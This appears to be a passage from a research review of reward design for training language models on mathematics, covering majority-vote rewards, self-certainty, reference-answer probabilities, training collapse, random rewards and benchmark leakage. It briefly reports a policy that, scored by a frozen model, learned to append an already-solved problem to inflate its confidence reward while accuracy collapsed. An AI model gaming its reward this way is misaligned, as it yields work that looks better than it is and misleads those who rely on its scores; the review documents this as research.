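Training on answers alone probably improves proofs somewhat, since it tends to favour sound reasoning, but it leaves a large gap in proof ability. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose developers relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, nearly matches QED-Nano on final answers (67.0% against 67.5%) but scores 12 points lower on one proof benchmark and 19 points lower on the other. Larger Qwen models write better proofs, but they differ in size as well as training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the answer rewards.

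Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and overlook obvious flaws when checking them. A human evaluator in Qu and colleagues' study found circular arguments and unjustified simplifications in the work of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and attributed these flaws to training on final answers.

Rewards for valid reasoning can improve answers too. QED-Nano gained 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench during reinforcement learning, although Qu and colleagues gave it no answer-only problems. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) studies logic puzzles in ordinary language. Its reward, based on formal verification, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an answer accuracy 3.2 points higher than the best competing method did. With Qwen3-8B, answer accuracy was already close to its ceiling and differed little between methods, but the trained model still did better on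 formal checks of its proof steps.

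## Rewards without an answer key or a checker

An exact-match reward needs an answer key and a checker, which is a program that compares the policy's answers with the key. Some methods replace the key with a signal from the policy itself, such as its most common answer or its confidence. Others keep the key but drop the checker, and reward reasoning that makes the policy more likely to write the answer in the key.

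### Majority voting

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the policy's most common answer as the answer key. The policy writes 64 solutions to a problem, and a program extracts the final answers and counts how often each appears. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it has the most common answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains on 32 of the 64 solutions. Whenever the problem comes up again, the program chooses the key again from new solutions, so the key can change during training.

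Zuo and colleagues named their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because they trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. They trained on each benchmark separately, going through the AIME problems 80 times, the AMC problems 30 times and the MATH-500 problems 10 times.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
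| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much on MATH-500 when its rewards were based on its own answers as when they were based on the real answers to the same questions. It also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so it did more than memorise its own answers.

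Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish a response. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the middle-level ones, so mathematical difficulty can't have been the main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its responses averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. The Qwen2.5-Math models may also have seen the 2024 AIME problems in pretraining, which could have inflated the AIME figures.

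### When the most common answer is wrong

At the start of the AIME run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a wrong answer appears 4 times in a group of 64, the right answer appears once, and the other 59 answers are wrong and scattered. The four majority solutions wrongly get 1 and the right solution wrongly gets 0, but the other 59 correctly get 0, so 92% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong majority answer a "lucky hit". The starting model's mistakes were scattered too, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers.

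They conclude that such rewards give a reliable training signal. However, the share of correct rewards is a misleading measure of reliability. In the example, giving every solution a reward of 0 would be correct 98% of the time and teach the policy nothing. The majority vote is worse because it rewards only wrong solutions. Its false-negative rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 4/63, so J is about −0.06 and training favours wrong answers.

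TTRL's gains are more likely to come from problems where the majority answer is right, because the rewards there are the same as those from an answer key. On the other problems, the policy already seldom gave the right answer, so its accuracy has less room to fall. Progress on the first group can then carry over to the second.

Scattered mistakes protect the policy only while they stay scattered. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, derive the GRPO advantages for a majority answer with a share v of the group:

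$$A_{\text{majority}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad A_{\text{others}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

The table applies these formulas to groups of 64 in which the majority is wrong and one solution is right.

| Copies of the wrong majority answer | Correct rewards | Advantage of the majority answer | Advantage of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 73% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
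| 32 | 48% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 48 | 23% | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 63 | 0% | +0.13 | −7.94 |

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gets a larger share of the vote each round. By the last row, GRPO very strongly discourages the only right solution. Once that solution disappears, all the rewards are equal, so the group no longer affects the policy.

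### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead of agreement. Their method, Intuitor, looks at the probabilities that the policy assigns to every possible next token and measures how far they are from uniform. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of N tokens, the reward is

$$\text{self-certainty}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\big(N\,p_t(j)\big)$$

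where U is the uniform distribution and p_t(j) is the probability of token j at position t. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right. It works as a reward only if the policy tends to be more confident when its reasoning is sound.

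Zhao and colleagues trained several models with GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Starting model | Before training | Exact match | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | Not tested | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 75.8% | Not tested | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.2% | 47.6% |

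Each figure comes from one greedy answer per problem, so differences of two points mean little. The three rewards did about equally well in these short runs, where one pass through the MATH problems took about 59 updates.

The model that scores answers has to be updated along with the policy. When Zhao and colleagues took confidence scores from a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy supplied the scores. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the run lasted only 150 steps, and that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

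Training with self-certainty before exact match may also help. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% on MATH-500 after one pass with self-certainty and then one with exact match, compared with 64.4% after two passes with exact match. Averaging the two advantages in a single run didn't help.

### The probability of the reference answer

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), needs a reference answer but no checker. The policy writes its reasoning z for a problem x. The training program then adds the reference answer y* and computes how likely the policy was to write it at that point:

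$$R(z)=\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)$$

If the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, exact match gives a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The two rewards are equal on average if there is only one correct way to write the answer, but VeriFree's doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples. It also distinguishes reasoning that makes the right answer 5% likely from reasoning that makes it 1% likely, while exact match usually gives both 0.

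The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[R(z)\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The part with z makes useful reasoning more probable. The part with y* trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, much as supervised fine-tuning would, but gives more weight to reasoning that already leads to that answer.

Although VeriFree can't accept a wrong answer, it can give a low reward to a right one written differently from the key, such as when the key is 1/2 and the policy's reasoning leads it to write 0.5. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

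Long answers cause another difficulty, because their probability is a product over many tokens. A related method, RLPR, uses the average token probability instead. For a ten-token answer with nine tokens at 99% and one at 1%, the product is 0.009 and the average is 0.89. The average is less sensitive to one unusual word in a correct answer, but it would be just as high if the unlikely token were the digit that matters.

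Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, RLPR's reward ranked right responses above wrong ones about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. The advantage is probably smaller in mathematics, where most answers are short and rules already work well. Neither method helps with problems that have no reference answer, but a fixed reference prevents the reward from drifting towards the answers the policy already tends to give.

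### Collapse in longer training

Majority voting and self-certainty don't check answers against anything outside the model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 DAPO problems with majority voting and four rewards based on confidence. With every reward, accuracy rose at first and later fell. Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts mostly changed when the decline began. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

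The rewards failed in different ways:

- Multiplying the token probabilities favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the product. The policy's answers became too brief.
- Rewarding low average entropy (the policy's uncertainty about the next token) favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. In one majority-vote run, Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

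He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training makes the answers a policy already tends to give more likely. For majority voting, an ideal update with KL penalty β multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 25% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. With β = 1 and each update starting from the latest policy, three updates raise the wrong answer to 87% and reduce the right one to 3.5%. If the starting percentages were swapped, the same updates would raise the right answer to 87%.

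Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update increases its share. It also treats each problem separately, whereas real training uses the same weights for all of them. In a test that trained on each of 25 problems separately with a confidence reward, the policy's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But when He and colleagues trained on problems where the favoured solution was mostly wrong, the policy learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

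Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained with a self-generated reward stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and began solving only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. This can happen when a policy becomes more consistent on the problems it still solves.

### Set size and training length

TTRL's gains are consistent with these collapses, because Zuo et al. trained on small sets and stopped early. He et al. tested the effect of training set size directly by training with majority voting on random subsets of the DAPO problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the policy never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

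He and colleagues suggest that a policy can overfit a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems. Another possible reason is that the policy's sampled answers soon match on each of the 32 problems, so the advantages in GRPO's formula become zero and the reward stops changing the policy. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers differ, which reinforces behaviour that increases agreement on any problem, such as putting the same symbol in every answer box.

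The AIME set in TTRL has 30 problems and the AMC set, which is larger than the usual one, has 83, so both are within the stable range. MATH-500 is outside it, but Zuo and colleagues went through the set only 10 times, for a total of 5,000 problem visits. The subset runs by He and colleagues had 19,200 visits, and their longest runs had about 68,000, so the MATH-500 run probably ended before a collapse could develop.

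Whether majority-vote rewards stay correct also depends on the starting model. In He and colleagues' runs on the DAPO problems, almost none of the rewards were correct by step 40 with Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With a 1.5B DeepSeek model already trained on long solutions, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout.

A stable run with rising scores doesn't prove that the votes were right. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers on these problems were correct, but accuracy on the AIME and AMC had improved.

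### Checking the majority answer in Lean

JURY-RL adds an outside check to majority voting. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a set of models translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, checks the translation and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Each group of eight solutions needs only one check, rather than one for every different answer.

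If no proof is found, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. Chen and colleagues then use a fallback reward that slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. For example, if four solutions give the majority answer, three agree on another and one gives a third, the paper's settings produce advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42 respectively, so the fallback mostly promotes the runner-up. If the four minority answers are all different, each majority solution gets −1 and each of the others gets +1.

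Chen and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, including programming and general knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.40% with JURY-RL and 35.56% with the answer key. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.90% with either reward, and Llama averaged 0.3 points higher with JURY-RL. The table averages only the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer key | JURY-RL | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
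|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2% | 38.7% | 39.1% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% | 32.0% | 32.8% | 31.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 48.4% | 46.9% | 43.1% | 44.0% |

In mathematics alone, the largest policy, Qwen2.5-7B, still did better when trained with the answer key than with JURY-RL, mainly because of its AIME results. On the 2024 exams, it scored 18.3% with the key and 13.8% with JURY-RL.

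One comparison in the paper shows how much such results can vary. Chen and colleagues tested a version of JURY-RL that rewards the majority answer whether the proof succeeds or fails. By the paper's formulas, this is the same reward as plain majority voting. Yet its nine-benchmark average for Qwen2.5-7B was 34.2%, compared with 41.4% for majority voting. They attribute the difference to rewarding the majority answer when the proof fails, but majority voting does that too, so the difference must come from chance or something else that differed between the runs. The standard JURY-RL led majority voting by only 2.5 points on the same average. It led for all three models, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

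This is the Lean check mentioned earlier, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. It also added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step when all the answers were new, though stored results reduced the added time later in training.

Even a much less accurate check can help. In Gupta and Joshi's method, a tool-based verifier gives some votes more weight than others. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were right, but the method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the votes the verifier rejected hurt performance. Obtaining answer keys for some of the problems is another way to prevent collapse.

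### Stabilising the vote without an outside check

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make majority voting more reliable using only the policy's own answers. They found that very common answers are usually right and very rare ones usually wrong, while those in between are hard to judge. Their method, DDRL, makes three changes to TTRL:

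- It trains on the majority answer and the rarest answers, and leaves out those in between. Majority solutions make up at most half of the selection.
- It gives majority solutions an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the vote. GRPO gives a majority of 4 in 64 an advantage of +3.87, which is largest when the vote is least convincing.
- After reinforcement learning, it samples 128 more solutions per problem and fine-tunes the policy on some of those that agree with the majority.

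For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 rose from 45.9% with TTRL to 52.9% with DDRL. The changes to selection and advantages contributed 1.1 points of the 7-point gain, and the final fine-tuning contributed 5.9. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 4.5 points, mostly from the change to selection, and Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.3.

DDRL can still reinforce a wrong majority. In the earlier group of 64, it would reward the four wrong solutions and choose 28 of the rarest answers as negative examples. If the scattered answers are all different, the right solution has a 47% chance of being among those 28. The DDRL experiments used the same small sets and numbers of passes as TTRL, so they don't test whether DDRL prevents collapse in longer training.

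Other methods without an outside check use similar safeguards. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes one that gives several answers partial weight and another that updates only the tokens the policy is uncertain about. Its own method accepts a majority answer only if agreement is strong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such methods delay collapse but can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal theory of when the policy's own labels can be trusted.

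## Why random and incorrect rewards can raise scores

Majority votes and confidence scores use no answer key, yet they improved some Qwen models about as much as exact match did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how little information a reward can contain and still raise scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and gave each run a different reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

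| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Its answer matches the key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| A single problem | Its answer matches the key, but training uses only one problem | 26.0 points |
| Incorrect answers | Its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
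| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | It contains an answer box that isn't empty | 13.8 points |

The ranking depends on when training stops. At step 150, the policy rewarded for format scored 71.4% and the one rewarded by coin toss scored 65.0%. By step 300, the format policy had fallen to 63.2% and the coin-toss policy had risen to 70.8%.

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any response that contained the word "python", and any response that didn't repeat a string more than ten times. Both rewards helped the Qwen2.5-Math models and did little for most others.

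The main results didn't carry over to other model families. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one. The OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, gained substantially only from rewards based on correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from rewards based on correct answers and majority votes, but the weaker rewards generally left the Llama models' scores about the same or lowered them.

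### A reward with no information

A coin toss accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so J is zero. If half of 16 rollouts are right, the toss rewards four right and four wrong ones on average. A good policy doesn't escape this. Most of the rollouts it gets rewarded for are right, but so are most of those it gets penalised for. Because the advantage A is independent of the response y, the expected update without clipping is

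$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=0$$

Random errors in an informative reward only slow learning, but here there is nothing left to learn from.

Shao and colleagues found gains of 15 to 20 points when they rewarded responses at random with probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and even 0.1%, though the speed of improvement varied. At 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain any reward, or about one group per step with 64 problems per step.

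The result for incorrect answers is less surprising. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so matching them rewards largely correct reasoning. They also suggest that a policy must still produce a readable answer to match any label. Some of the labels may also have been right, since Zhu and Kang rechecked a similar set and found that some of its labels were.

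### Clipping and habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues' explanation of why random rewards can raise scores has two premises. The first is that clipping makes the expected update nonzero. Once a token's probability rises above the upper clipping limit, positive advantages no longer affect the update but negative ones still do, so random rewards push the probability back down. Below the lower limit, they push it back up.

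With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes this token down. A token that starts at 0.02 has a limit of 0.024, which it can easily exceed. On balance, clipping favours tokens the policy already tends to write.

The second premise is that the policy's habits happen to be good. In 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to over 90%. The Llama models and the base OLMo 2 model had no such habit to amplify. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote code 98% of the time, but was right more often when it didn't.

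Shao and colleagues tested how much this habit matters by making each response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also tried withholding rewards from responses that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding incorrect answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. Code is therefore an important but incomplete explanation.

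After 150 steps of training with correct rewards, the policy attempted 263 of the 500 problems without code, up from 175 before training. With random rewards, the number fell to 90.

The evidence for the clipping premise is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and the average gain disappeared. But two of these also cut the number of updates to an eighth. When they switched clipping off in the code, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

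*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) provides some supporting evidence by comparing GRPO with other algorithms. Random rewards left accuracy flat with RLOO and REBEL, two alternatives to GRPO, but accuracy could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO also drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start.

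Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in 2025. In their 2026 revision, they make clipping the main explanation and say that such gains don't reflect real improvements in capability.

### Problems the model had seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that clipping favours likely tokens but disagree about what it amplifies. They argue that Qwen's pretraining data included the benchmark problems and their solutions, and that random rewards help the model retrieve the answers.

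To test this, they gave models the first part of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question about 2²⁴ word for word from the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", then solved it correctly. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
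| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after the models' release, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. This pattern is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems leaked into Qwen's training data.

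Shao and colleagues' AIME results also fit this explanation. On the 2024 exams, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exams, which are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Leaked problems don't prove that random rewards work through recall, so Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems that couldn't have leaked. A program generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps, with 700 for training and 300 for testing in each set. The answers were long decimals that the policy almost never matched exactly, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit. For an answer a and a key b, it was

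$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, the policy improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

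The experiment shows that random rewards don't help Qwen with every kind of mathematics. It isolates the effect of leakage less clearly, because long decimal arithmetic also differs from competition problems in other ways. Writing code and guessing its output, for example, may help with a geometry problem but not with an answer that needs ten exact digits. The rewards also differed in form, since the correct reward gave fractional scores and the random reward gave only zeros and ones.

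*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But its tests classify questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

### Objections to the clipping explanation

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

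This comparison isn't decisive, because the unclipped part averages zero. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a constant push grows in proportion to that number. A constant push one-seventeenth as large would match the random total after about 17² = 289 updates. The calculation doesn't establish whether the correction is that consistent.

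Their experiments are a stronger objection. They used the same settings as Shao and colleagues except for the prompt, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the policy more confident, steadily lowering its entropy, but accuracy could also improve without clipping, even as entropy rose. The gain therefore doesn't seem to require the policy to concentrate on its most probable responses.

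Greater confidence wasn't enough to raise accuracy either. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME exams, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, did improve on those problems.

They conclude that stronger models benefit more from random rewards, and explain this by the signal that the rewards destroy. If n of G rollouts are right, correct rewards would give the right ones a total of n(1 − n/G) above the group average. Random rewards give them zero on average, so the expected loss is

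$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the lost signal is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve, because the lost signal is small only when there was little to learn. The formula also gives 1.75 when just two rollouts are right, so training should be equally steady for a very weak model.

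The fine-tuned Llama is still important because it shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. In a run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at about step 150. But Chen and colleagues say both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out recall. They regard the failure of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the benchmark, as evidence that leakage alone isn't enough to raise scores.

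The published results are hard to reconcile because the training settings differ. Oertell et al., for example, limited responses to 1,024 tokens and trained with a fifth of the learning rate that Shao et al. and Chen et al. used.

### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat the gain from random rewards as a measurement of the model. If the reward carries no information about which answers are right, any reliable improvement must come from abilities the model already has and from information in the prompt. They use the term "reachability" for what further training can bring out of a model.

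They used generated arithmetic word problems, which can't have leaked into the training data, and two saved checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one had been trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. In one experiment, they trained both checkpoints on the same fixed set of rollouts with the same fixed random rewards. They did 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

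| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Before training | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from the same rollouts. Both had the same number of right answers rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the difference.

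Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, one of 32 runs raised a later checkpoint's accuracy on real questions from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A cue about the kind of task was apparently enough to activate some useful behaviour.

Mao and colleagues found that neither correct nor random rewards helped much after 34 billion tokens of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After the next 5 billion tokens, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, because four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

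The last stage is much less stable than the other two. Among 12 checkpoints from this part of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so even random changes could produce a positive average if a few runs reached a good strategy by chance. Choosing the best of 32 runs also requires an answer key, so the best scores overstate what random rewards achieve alone.

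These results still rule out leaked answers as the only cause. They also complicate the finding that OLMo 2 doesn't benefit from random rewards, which now seems to depend on the checkpoint and the task. Similarly, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to how well the model already suits the task. Mao and colleagues don't know what the policies learned, but suggest it may be only a better way of choosing tokens.

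### Prompts that depress the starting score

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported starting scores well below those from Qwen's developers or from standardised tests. Some trained models even scored below a properly measured starting model.

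Shao and colleagues' own tests show how much the prompt matters. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and the share of its responses from which the checker could extract an answer.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
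| Short instructions from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* features a prompt of Latin placeholder text that raised accuracy to 68.8% without any training. That 19.4-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards. Training with random rewards ends only 2.0 points above 68.8%, while training with correct rewards ends 9.7 points above it. This baseline is somewhat generous to the untrained model, because other placeholder texts didn't always help.

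Unreadable answers could account for nearly all of the gain from the format reward. With the default prompt, 78.9% of the model's responses were readable and 49.4% were correct, so the model was right in 62.6% of its readable responses. If the unreadable ones had been correct equally often, making them readable would have added 13.2 points to accuracy, close to the 13.8 that the format reward added. But readability doesn't explain all differences in accuracy, since the "Math Problem" prompt gave fewer readable answers than the default prompt and higher accuracy.

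Wu and colleagues found that a chat template had lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for that drop, as in the Dr. GRPO experiments.

Comparing a trained model with a starting model tested under better settings isn't entirely fair, because those settings might help the trained model too. The fairest test uses the same range of prompts for both models. When Shao and colleagues trained with three of these prompts, the final scores were similar, so the better prompts mainly raised the starting score and made the gain from training smaller.

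### Controls that separate teaching from eliciting

A reward teaches if the policy learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and elicits if the policy only makes better use of what it could already do. Clipping, recall and prompt format are all ways of eliciting, and several may operate in the same run. An experimenter can control for them without knowing which ones are present.

| Control | What it helps to exclude |
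|---|---|
| The starting model with its best ordinary prompt | Recovery from a poor prompt |
| A run that rewards only the format | Learning to finish and box an answer |
| Runs with random rewards | Habits that training strengthens without information |
| Models from several families | Habits peculiar to one family |
| Problems newer than the model, or generated ones | Recall of the benchmark |

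In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and running spurious rewards as a baseline. Random rewards need runs with several seeds, because the gain from a single run could be far above or below the average. The average gain is a rough estimate of what training achieves without information about correctness. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, rewarding correct answers gains 29.1 points, or 7.7 after subtracting the average gain from random rewards. The subtraction is only approximate, since a policy rewarded for correct answers may learn some of the same habits because they help it reach those answers.

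Comparing rewards also requires a starting model with room to improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, gained little from any reward, including a reward for correct answers. Good and bad rewards would therefore look alike on such a model.

Some of the studies described earlier include a suitable control, such as Zhu and Kang's format reward and Fan and colleagues' untrained reward model. The untrained model was a demanding control because, unlike a coin toss, it may consistently favour some kinds of text. It produced most of the gain for a small Llama model, so large gains from an uninformative source aren't confined to Qwen.

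The weakest comparisons, such as TTRL's large gain on MATH-500, report only the gain over the starting model, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and older benchmarks. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on other families. These failures don't show that TTRL's majority voting can't work on non-Qwen models, because Shao and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings for each model, and Zuo and colleagues did report gains for Llama.

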